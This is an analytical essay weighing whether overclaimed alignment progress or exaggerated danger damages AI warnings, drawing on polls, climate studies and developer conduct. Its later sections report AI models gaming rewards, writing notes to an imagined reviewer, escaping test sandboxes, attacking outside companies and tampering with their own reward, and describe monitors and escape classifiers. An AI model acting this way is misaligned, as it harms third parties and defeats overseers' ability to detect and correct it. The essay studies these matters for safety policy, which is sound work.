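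Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two industry-affiliated advocacy groups. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and argued that both sides can fairly be accused of running an influence campaign.

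The analysis shows that people with a financial interest helped spread the backlash, but not how many people dismissed the warnings because of it. Johnston looked for accounts promoting the attacks, and the most active accounts on a subject often belong to people who work on it. Many posts also came from commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who saw the warnings as hype.

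These attacks had circulated for a long time, but each became much more common just after Coxon resigned. If the exposure of earlier reassurances had caused the increase, it should have come in late July and August, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and Anthropic began to correct its first account. A warning that attracted enormous attention and brought the prospect of regulation seems a better explanation. However, exposed reassurances might do damage only when a new warning arrives, so the timing doesn't rule them out as a cause.

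### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Within days of the July statement, critics called it virtue signalling, naive about China, and a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists these criticisms and adds that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. Companies can reply that a company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals, so stopping together requires an agreement. Amodei says that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support.

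In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf makes a more detailed case against Amodei's plan. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so a legal requirement would burden its rivals more. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In Karpf's summary, Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

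Amodei pointed out that banks sometimes have supervisors working alongside their staff. Karpf answers that this works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and expects voluntary evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Karpf distrusts Amodei but doesn't call the danger imaginary. He and Trump both rejected Amodei's account, but Trump concluded that AI needed little regulation, while Karpf concluded that the government should take more control. Lower trust in a company can therefore increase demand for safeguards, which a poll that measured only trust would miss.

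People suspected AI warnings of being marketing before September. When Amodei wrote about AI's dangers in January, Quartz said the essay "reads as a positioning statement". The suspicion has some merit, since warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise its power. But parts of the September warnings are hard to explain as advertising. An admission that OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less effective should worry customers, so a sceptic could reasonably believe it while discounting the forecast that AI agents could take over the internet, which might impress investors.

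Anyone who calls the warnings marketing also has to explain the range of people who signed the July statement. They included senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a rule that helped Anthropic at its rivals' expense would not obviously help all four. The established companies might still all gain from rules that smaller competitors and open-source developers found hard to meet, but a slowdown could reduce the value of many employees' shares.

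Alex Shultz, a journalist who dislikes both the industry's hype and its politics, did not trust Anthropic at all and saw that as a reason to ask Coxon for harder evidence. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) points out that Coxon had apparently worked at Anthropic for only a few months and had given vague warnings with little detail about what happened inside. Shultz also complains that companies had been late to admit to hacking incidents and had treated them with a "shoulder shrug". This complaint comes closest to blaming earlier reassurance, but it is about late disclosure, and Shultz doesn't say that anyone had falsely claimed to have solved alignment.

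### What the polls found

Several organisations surveyed Americans about AI before the July incidents and after the September warnings. They asked different questions:

| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023) | 20 November 2023, 1,989 US adults | How concerned, if at all, people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
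| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 US adults | Concern about the same possibility | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity was to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Pew Research Center (2026) | 22 to 28 June 2026, US adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
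| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026, Americans surveyed online | How great a risk there was of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% high or moderate |
| YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) | 18 to 21 September 2026, US adults | How serious the risks of AI were | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
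| Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The breakdown of the Politico poll comes from a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. The 63% total matches the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The survey ran from the day before Trump's "hoax" posts to the day after them. Only 7% of respondents said there was no risk at all. More respondents favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems than continuing it (48% to 31%), and more would rather make AI safer than keep America's lead over other countries (43% to 37%).

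The 27% from June and the 63% from September do not show that belief in extinction more than doubled. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could tell one pollster that it is unlikely and another that the risk is moderate, and so count towards the 63% but not the 27%. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people may be concerned about a very unlikely event if it would be terrible enough.

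Surveys from before July show that worry about AI was already common. In Pew's polls, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved for three years. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. But in Jain's June poll only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so many of the people who thought it might end humanity did not treat it as urgent. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. The warnings may have affected people's attention to the danger more than their belief in it.

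The party gap appeared before the September warnings. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. The 24-point gap in the September poll is much larger, but its question was about the seriousness of AI's risks in general. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the different question and how much from the president's remarks.

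### Did earlier claims of progress make people doubt the warnings?

If around two-thirds or more of people expressed some concern, the public could not have lost much faith in the warnings, though the figure might have been higher without the earlier claims. The gap between the parties also suggests a different cause. Democrats and Republicans had the same opportunity to hear that models were becoming better aligned, so those claims would explain the gap only if Republicans had heard them more often or reacted to them more strongly. The White House's opposition to AI regulation seems a more likely explanation.

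Claims of progress should also have most affected the people who followed them closely. Few ordinary voters had read Leike's post from January or the system card for Mythos Preview, and people don't lose trust over claims they never heard. Many employees at AI companies had read them, and more than 1,200 of those employees signed the July statement. They also had private information, so their trust in the warnings doesn't show how a well-informed outsider would react.

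Some outsiders changed their minds and became more worried. The philosopher Seth Lazar, previously a prominent sceptic of the idea that people might lose control of AI, said in September that the evidence since GPT-4 had shown people like him to be wrong. A pseudonymous writer, QC, described coping with the worry by vaguely hoping that alignment would happen by default, until the Hugging Face attack made that implausible. This sounds like complacency, followed by a greater willingness to believe warnings once the reassurance had failed. Two people who chose to speak publicly are very weak evidence, but they are describing how an optimistic belief affected them.

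The claims were also a weak test of the hypothesis. Most were hedged, and the incidents contradicted a broad reading of them more than a literal one. Anthropic's correction of its July account was technical and drew much less attention than Coxon's resignation. An executive who announced on television that alignment was solved, and then presided over a disaster, might lose far more credibility.

### Earlier warnings that seemed excessive

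Critics of the September warnings complained much more about exaggerated danger than about exaggerated progress. Some earlier warnings about AI do give grounds for that complaint. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, impersonation and misleading news. The press often described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in stages, released the full model that November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

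The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm if it meant that the model itself would do serious harm. But OpenAI was more careful than the headlines, calling its decision to delay the full release an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. People did later use more capable language models for spam and impersonation, so the warning may have been early rather than wrong. The delay probably prevented little, since two recent graduates published their own version in August 2019. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so anyone who remembers the warning as hype has a reason to doubt him now. However, the arguments that Trump, Sacks, Karpf and Shultz made in September 2026 were not about GPT-2.

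Sacks used *Lessons from a Chimp*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 critique of scheming research, to dismiss tests for scheming. In 2026 he again suggested that the alarm was manufactured, even though agents had by then attacked real companies. More careful research in 2025 therefore probably wouldn't have persuaded him, but it might have made the whole field harder for other people to dismiss.

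The institute's researchers had criticised exaggerated evidence, so its 2026 report of agents acting against real people probably deserves more weight than a similar report from someone who had always been alarmed. This assumes that the institute gains nothing from alarm.

Amodei's past statements also both help and hurt his credibility. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, which he thought had often used exaggerated language, but said that real danger was now considerably closer. In September he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. His call for a slowdown is therefore stronger evidence than the same call from someone who had wanted a pause all along. But critics can ask why they should believe this call if, as he says, earlier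 ones came too soon. Leike did something similar on a smaller scale when he said publicly that an alarmed internal memo had aged badly.

His forecast could create the next such case. If no group of agents is capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, people may remember it as a false alarm, although he wrote only that he worried this could happen. If developers slow down and improve their safeguards, the danger may not appear, partly because people listened, as happened with the year 2000 problem.

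### Exaggerated danger or exaggerated progress?

On the available evidence, exaggerated danger has probably damaged the credibility of AI warnings more than exaggerated progress has. Critics who use words like "hoax", "doomer" and "psyop" are accusing someone of inventing a danger, and Sacks cited a real paper about exaggerated evidence. The theory of credibility also predicts that a false alarm will usually do more damage to the next warning than a false reassurance.

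This comparison understates the effect of false reassurance because it counts only the arguments that critics make in public. People who oppose regulation have good reason to mention old false alarms but not old false reassurances, which would suggest that companies need more supervision. Someone who thinks the September warnings were hype may also have absorbed the idea that models are now well aligned, without remembering where it came from, and would not mention it when asked for reasons. A politician's stated reason for opposing regulation may also not be the real one.

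Financial interests, party loyalty and suspicion of companies that sell AI while warning about it can explain most of the disbelief, even without earlier errors. They also make those errors more useful to critics, because people who already want to dismiss a warning will look for a past exaggeration to cite. Researchers who warn carefully at least give them fewer examples.

None of the polls asked the same people about AI before and after they learned that a reassurance was wrong. A survey experiment could measure the effect fairly cheaply. Researchers would show a random half of participants Anthropic's April statement that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model, then tell everyone about the July attacks and Amodei's warning. If 63% of the people who had not seen the statement believed the warning, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting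 a fall to 58% among those who had seen it.

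## Do claims of progress reduce what people will pay for safeguards?

An overclaim about alignment can do harm without damaging anyone's credibility if people believe it and stop paying for safeguards. Experiments on other topics suggest that people relax when they hear that a problem is nearly solved. News of a partial or risky fix usually has little effect, and sometimes makes people try harder. The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Anthropic spent heavily on safety in the same months that it reported its best alignment results, but it also skipped some fairly cheap precautions.

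### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose there is a chance *p* of an accident that would cost *L*, and a safeguard would remove a share *r* of that chance. The safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than

*r* × *p* × *L*

Suppose *L* is $1 billion and *r* is 0.5. If the true risk is 20%, the safeguard is worth up to $100 million. A buyer who believes the risk is 6.5%, the middle of the range Dalrymple gave in January 2026 for the risk of extinction, will pay at most $32.5 million and will wrongly refuse every safeguard priced between that and $100 million.

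The less a worthwhile safeguard costs, the more a buyer loses by refusing it. If the risk is 20% and the safeguard is worth 100, refusing it at a price of 90 loses only 10, while refusing it at 35 loses 65. Exaggerating the danger can instead lead buyers to overpay. If the optimists are right that the risk is 6.5%, a buyer who believes it is 20% might pay 90 for a safeguard worth 32.5.

Good news about alignment can also change *r*. A safeguard becomes less useful if better training has already removed the failures it would have caught. But progress can also make a safeguard work better. Developers use models to monitor other models, for example, and a more trustworthy model makes a better monitor. The net effect depends on what the listener believed before:

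| Belief before the good news | Belief after it | Most they would pay before | Most they would pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 20%, safeguard removes half of it | Risk 6.5%, safeguard removes half | 100 | 32.5 |
| Risk 20%, safeguard removes half of it | Risk 6.5%, safeguard removes 90% | 100 | 58.5 |
| Risk 20%, safeguard removes a tenth of it | Risk 6.5%, safeguard removes half | 20 | 32.5 |
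| Risk 90%, safeguard removes a hundredth of it | Risk 50%, safeguard removes 30% | 9 | 150 |

In the second row, the listener pays less even though the safeguard has become much better. Even a safeguard that removed all the remaining risk would be worth only 65, so no improvement could have prevented the drop. Good news raises payment mainly among people who had thought safeguards hardly worked. The last row describes someone who expected a disaster whatever anyone did, and so had little reason to pay to prevent one.

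Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He said basic methods of using AI to help people oversee AI had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. If the risk would otherwise be 20% (an illustrative figure), that effort would remove 65% of it and be worth up to 130.

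Greenblatt's 7% is close to Dalrymple's estimate, but Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt assumed the world would pay for a great deal of it. Someone who heard only the number and concluded that paying for that progress was unnecessary would have misunderstood Greenblatt.

### Messages about progress

Climate change is a useful comparison because people have had real progress to report while most of the costly work remained. In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the rate of progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distressed about it and were less motivated to help reduce emissions than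 those who read the pessimistic one.

Hornsey and Fielding had considered that good news might encourage people by making them feel their efforts could work, but it didn't. In terms of the formula, the optimistic message lowered *p* without raising *r*. An earlier survey of 574 people found a similar pattern, with motivation strongly related to negative emotions and much less to hopeful ones.

The main finding compares good news with bad news, so it doesn't show that good news left people less motivated than no news would have. Also, the experiment measured motivation, and less motivated people might still pay the same tax or support the same law.

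*Goals as Excuses or Guides* (Fishbach and Dhar, 2005) argues that people with several goals treat progress on one as permission to attend to another, which may explain why progress makes people relax. In the paper's first experiment, 45 women who wanted to lose weight marked the distance to their ideal weight on a printed scale. The scale ran to either 25 pounds, which made the distance look short, or 5 pounds, which made it look long. When then offered a parting gift, 85% of the women with the 25-pound scale chose a chocolate bar over an apple, compared with 58% of those with the 5-pound scale. Actual progress can't explain the difference, because the women with the 25-pound scale reported having further to go.

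This result is fragile. The reported percentages imply that 22 of 26 women chose chocolate in one group and 11 of 19 in the other. If one woman in the first group had chosen the apple instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Fishbach and Dhar found similar effects in other settings, though those experiments were also small. In one, 50 students imagined doing something sensible, such as studying hard all day. Half rated how much progress toward a goal they would feel they had made, and half rated how committed they would feel. They then rated how likely they would be to do something at odds with that goal, such as going out with friends that night. The average was 4.73 out of 7 in the progress group and 3.97 in the commitment group. Thinking of the same work as progress rather than commitment apparently made students more willing to ease off afterward.

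People may also relax because of progress they only expect to make. Fishbach and Dhar questioned 52 students at the entrance to a university gym. Those on their way in were more interested in a fatty dinner that evening (3.58 out of 5) than those on their way out (2.88), and they rated their workout as more effective. Perhaps hard exercise makes heavy food less appealing. But if expected progress explains the difference, developers who expect future AI systems to do most of the alignment research might also relax before that work is done.

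The participants were all judging their own progress towards their goals. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how an AI company's staff respond when they see their own results improve than to how a politician or customer responds when reading about those results.

### Does a technical fix crowd out other effort?

Many climate researchers have worried that people will lose interest in cutting emissions once they hear of a technical fix. The most discussed fixes are solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Similarly, people who hear that a model now behaves well might lose interest in monitoring it.

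Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 American adults and found some support for the worry. Learning about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for policies to cut emissions. An indirect effect is the product of two links. If reading about carbon removal lowered the perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each point of threat went with 0.5 points of support for policy, the indirect effect would be a fall of 0.1 points. Total support could still stay the same if the reading also raised it in another way, such as by reminding people that the climate is changing.

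The same four researchers later ran two more experiments. Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* (2022) reports that the effects were very small or absent. Hart concluded that people who communicate with the public shouldn't worry much about mentioning carbon removal.

Few of these studies involve real payments. Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave each of 658 Germans €10, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 each. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about a form of solar geoengineering that sprays particles into the upper atmosphere, including its risks and benefits. That group bought 4.59 offsets on average, while the group that read only about climate change bought 4.00.

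The raw difference was not statistically significant. After adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, Merk and colleagues estimated that the information increased purchases by 0.77 offsets, which was significant. Even without this adjustment, the margins of error imply that the information is unlikely to have reduced purchases by more than about 0.14 offsets, or 3% of what people bought without it. However, Merk and colleagues excluded almost half of the people who completed the experiment, mostly for finishing too quickly to have read the text carefully.

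In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who hadn't. The raw difference could easily be due to chance, but an adjusted estimate of 3.5 percentage points was statistically significant. The increase came from people with egalitarian or community-minded views. Support rose from 79.8% to 86.1% among egalitarians but barely changed among people who favoured a more hierarchical society.

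Both studies adjusted their estimates using some answers that people gave after reading the information. That can bias an estimate, because the information may have affected those answers too. The safest conclusion is that neither study found any sign of a fall, and that the evidence for a rise is weak.

In a much larger experiment, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner placed Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group and counted how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Across about 340,000 people, mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal did little to raise or lower engagement, except when the messages were extreme. Liking a page is much easier than paying a tax, so the experiment is better evidence of people's interest than of what they would give up.

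The strength of the claim seems to matter more than whether a fix is mentioned. Raimi, Maki and colleagues found in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019) that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, among both conservatives and others. Cherry and colleagues summarise the result as showing that describing geoengineering as a major solution crowded out this support.

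Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) tested this in a group game in which players could contribute to reducing emissions. They varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally contributed more when geoengineering was available, but contributions fell significantly as it became more effective and more certain. Players who would benefit most from geoengineering tended to cut back, while those it could hurt contributed more to make it less important.

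If listeners treat alignment the same way, saying "this looks solvable, and here is what remains" should weaken safeguards only a little, while saying "this is solved" could weaken them a lot. But much of the extra effort in these studies probably came from fear of geoengineering itself. Among Merk and colleagues' readers, 42% said that learning about the particles had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% were less alarmed. An announcement that models behave better contains no such threat, so it may lower spending more than news of geoengineering does. Carbon removal is probably a closer parallel because it is less frightening, and studies of it found effects ranging from small to none.

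### Leaving the field

Garriga-Alonso left AI safety work in December 2025 because alignment seemed to be going well. Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, posted the month before, argued that existing tools "will probably suffice" and listed other problems that could use the freed attention, including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism. It also warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger.

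In the discussion that followed, Garriga-Alonso wrote that the world would be in terrible shape if all alignment researchers quit, and encouraged Anthropic's researchers to continue while others found something else to do.

This argument is about the value of one more researcher, which can be tiny even if the field as a whole is worth a great deal. Suppose the field's work cuts the risk of losing 1,000 from 20% to 5%, so that the work is worth 150. If one more person would only reduce the risk from 5% to 4.99%, their contribution is worth 0.1. Someone who could instead reduce the expected harm from bioterrorism by 0.2 would do more good by switching.

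The incidents of summer 2026 don't show whether it was a mistake for Garriga-Alonso to leave the field. Mythos 5 apparently behaved worse because Anthropic had left out some of its alignment training, but Garriga-Alonso had wanted developers to keep doing that kind of work. Other specialists who were fairly optimistic about current models, such as Hubinger, stayed in the field. Garriga-Alonso had also studied the research directly, so this case is weak evidence of how someone without that knowledge would respond to an exaggerated claim.

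### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that aimed to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the company was committing 20% of the computing power it had "secured so far".

Those last words limited the promise, because 20% of a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as a company adds computing power. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026.

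The team already planned to hand alignment research over to AI systems, a plan Leike described again in January 2026. Under this plan, progress would have made further spending more worthwhile. Leike pointed out that a company can add AI researchers more easily than human ones, because it only has to buy more chips. If AI did 99% of the tasks, the same number of people could produce about 100 times as much research. Once such a system could be trusted, each extra chip would remove more risk than before, which corresponds to a higher *r*.

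OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

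Competition is a more likely explanation than optimism about alignment. Leike had told Filan that nobody knew how to align superintelligence, and the complaint in 2024 was about priorities. Leike had also described the "alignment tax", the capability a developer gives up to make a system better aligned, and said that a chatbot that gave up too much would struggle against rival products. Long-term research also takes computing power that could be used for the next product.

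The promise may still have made other people complacent. Anyone who believed that a fifth of OpenAI's computing power was going to the problem had less reason to ask for further safeguards. A company can therefore give false reassurance about its safety spending as well as about its results.

### Anthropic's pauses and staff moves

Anthropic's conduct in spring 2026 is evidence that claiming progress does not always make a company complacent. In April, while calling Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, the company froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, for about a month. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During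 the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back only after fixing them.

In February it had already discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview itself. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

In a separate effort that began in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $19 million, and delaying products may have cost more.

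That gives a rough minimum for what Anthropic was willing to pay, but it doesn't show whether the good alignment results had lowered the maximum. A company willing to spend up to $200 million before those results, but only up to $50 million afterward, would have made the same decision both times.

Anthropic did the security work because it thought that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its older controls. These reasons had little to do with how well the model behaved. Anthropic's April claim of progress also came with a warning that the model's capability made it riskier, which gave people less reason to relax than a claim without one.

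Anthropic has some evidence that its checks on training were worth the money. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the released models Anthropic ran through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. But an ordinary training run that let some faulty environments through would expose a model to them much less heavily than this one did, so the checks probably prevented less harm than the experiment suggests.

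Other parts of the same account look more like complacency. Anthropic says its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In the tests that led to the July incidents, it had relied mainly on the test environment being set up correctly to keep its models off the internet. Human reviewers had also dismissed some accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

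After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped higher-risk training on those models for several weeks. While the internal tests were on hold, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. The classifier was running by the end of August. It took about a month to build, so it probably cost little compared with the company's work in the spring. Going without cheap safeguards does the most harm relative to their price.

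It isn't clear that good alignment results caused the gap. Staff may not have thought of a practice exercise as a place where a model could attack a real company. The release of Mythos 5 is a better example of test results making a safeguard look unnecessary. The alignment exercises that Anthropic left out would have reduced usability, and the tests at the time put their *r* close to zero. This could happen without anyone believing a public overclaim, because the company was relying on its own tests, which had missed the relevant failure.

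OpenAI also stopped work after its safeguards had failed. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that in late September the company disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, complains in the article that companies often run their most capable models internally without key safeguards. Chan thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name one.

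Testers often switch off filters on purpose, so missing safeguards aren't always a sign of complacency. It is more worrying when nothing replaces them. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The pauses at both companies fit the idea that people become more willing to pay for safeguards after a reassurance fails. But Anthropic published its account a month after disclosing its incidents, when it had good reason to emphasise how much it was doing. Pauses and staff moves are also easier to notice than a decision not to increase a budget. AI companies rarely publish their safety budgets in enough detail for outsiders to compare spending before and after a claim of progress. A useful record would give the share of computing power and staff time spent on safeguards, using the same definitions every year.

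### When other people bear the loss

A developer's willingness to pay also depends on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000 in total and the developer would bear 100 of it. If the developer correctly believes the risk is 20%, it will pay at most 10 for a safeguard that halves the risk, although the safeguard is worth 100 to everyone combined. If it believes the risk is 6.5%, it will pay at most 3.25. It would refuse a safeguard costing 50 in either case, so the reassurance would not change its decision.

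This may be why some researchers who think alignment is possible still expect companies to spend too little on it. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that people can build safe, aligned AI but that companies won't without regulation. He thinks they would need to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards people expect for dangers such as nuclear accidents.

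A law can raise the cost to the company. California's 2025 law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the state detected and punished half of all violations, the penalty would add at most $500,000 to what a developer should pay to keep one of its promises, much less than the earlier estimate of about $19 million in staff time. Developers also write their own frameworks, so one that believes its models are well aligned can promise less.

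Making the company pay for the whole accident would have a larger effect, but it would also make the company's beliefs matter more. In the example, a company that bore the full loss would pay up to 100 for the safeguard if it knew the true risk, but only 32.5 if it had been falsely reassured. False reassurance would now stop it from buying the safeguard, which costs 50.

A law that requires a particular safeguard avoids this problem, because the company has to install the safeguard whatever it believes about the risk. Claims of progress could still prevent such a law from passing if they persuade legislators or voters that the safeguard isn't worth its cost.

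## How can progress be reported without losing credibility?

A developer that keeps quiet about good alignment results deprives people of true information. A claim about those results is least likely to embarrass its author later if readers can tell exactly what it covers and how it could turn out to be wrong. Writing claims this way has drawbacks, which may be why developers don't always do it.

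### Stating the scope and the sample

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. By the same calculation as for the 520 deception prompts, the tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million similar runs. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

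The same arithmetic shows that a developer loses little by admitting a failure. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.47%. A developer who dismisses the failed run as a glitch and announces a perfect score will look dishonest if someone finds the record.

These limits apply only to conditions like those of the tests. A thousand ten-minute conversations without a failure are almost no evidence of how a model will behave in a 30-hour session on a networked computer, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during runs of that kind. A useful statement of scope would therefore include the length of the runs, the tools the model had, whether the usual filters were on, and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. To avoid safetywashing, it would also include how much of the improvement would be expected from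 the model's greater capability alone.

Reporting progress carefully makes claims longer and less impressive. Large samples are also expensive, since 300,000 long runs at $50 each would cost $15 million. Describing a test in detail also helps other developers train their models to pass it.

### Giving probabilities that someone can score

Forecasters measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For each claim, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim held or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If seven of ten claims hold, a speaker who said 70% each time scores 0.21 and one who said 95% scores 0.27. The second speaker did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

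Ten claims are enough to expose serious overconfidence. If a speaker is 95% confident in each of ten independent claims, and that confidence is accurate, three or more will fail only about 1% of the time.

Risk reports often express likelihood in words instead of numbers. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four weaker claims, each based on different evidence. Two claims, one based on experience with earlier models and the other on the alignment assessment, are that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, one based on experiments with adversarially designed training and the other on a look at the actual training, are that it is "somewhat unlikely". Outsiders can score these estimates only if each term stands for a range of probabilities.

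With numbers, readers could also see how the four claims combine. Suppose the chance of such misalignment would otherwise be 20%, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to look good if the model is sound as if it is not. If the four are independent and all look good, the chance falls to 0.3%. But they may share a weakness, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If together they provide no more evidence than one alone, the chance falls to 7.7%, which few people would call very unlikely.

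Scoring forecasts works badly for rare catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens, a speaker who said 5% scores only about 0.0025 worse than one who said 0.1%. If one does happen, the score comes too late to help. Developers can instead make claims that are testable within months. For example, a developer might give a probability that its model will attack no outside system in its next million agent runs, or that outside testers will fail to make it deceive them.

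A speaker can still get a good score by predicting only easy things. Critics should therefore choose some of the questions, and comparisons between speakers are fair only when they answered the same questions. Stating probabilities may also help at the time of the announcement, as it did in the road-salting experiments. The drawback for the developer is a public list of its mistakes, which rivals and lawyers can quote.

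### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

If a developer hasn't said which evidence matters most, it can explain away almost any bad result as one of the less important ones. METR raised this problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

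Anthropic has done something like this for a claim about capability. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company crosses it if its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

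METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both are accurate, but someone who read "less than two" would probably assume the figure was well below two.

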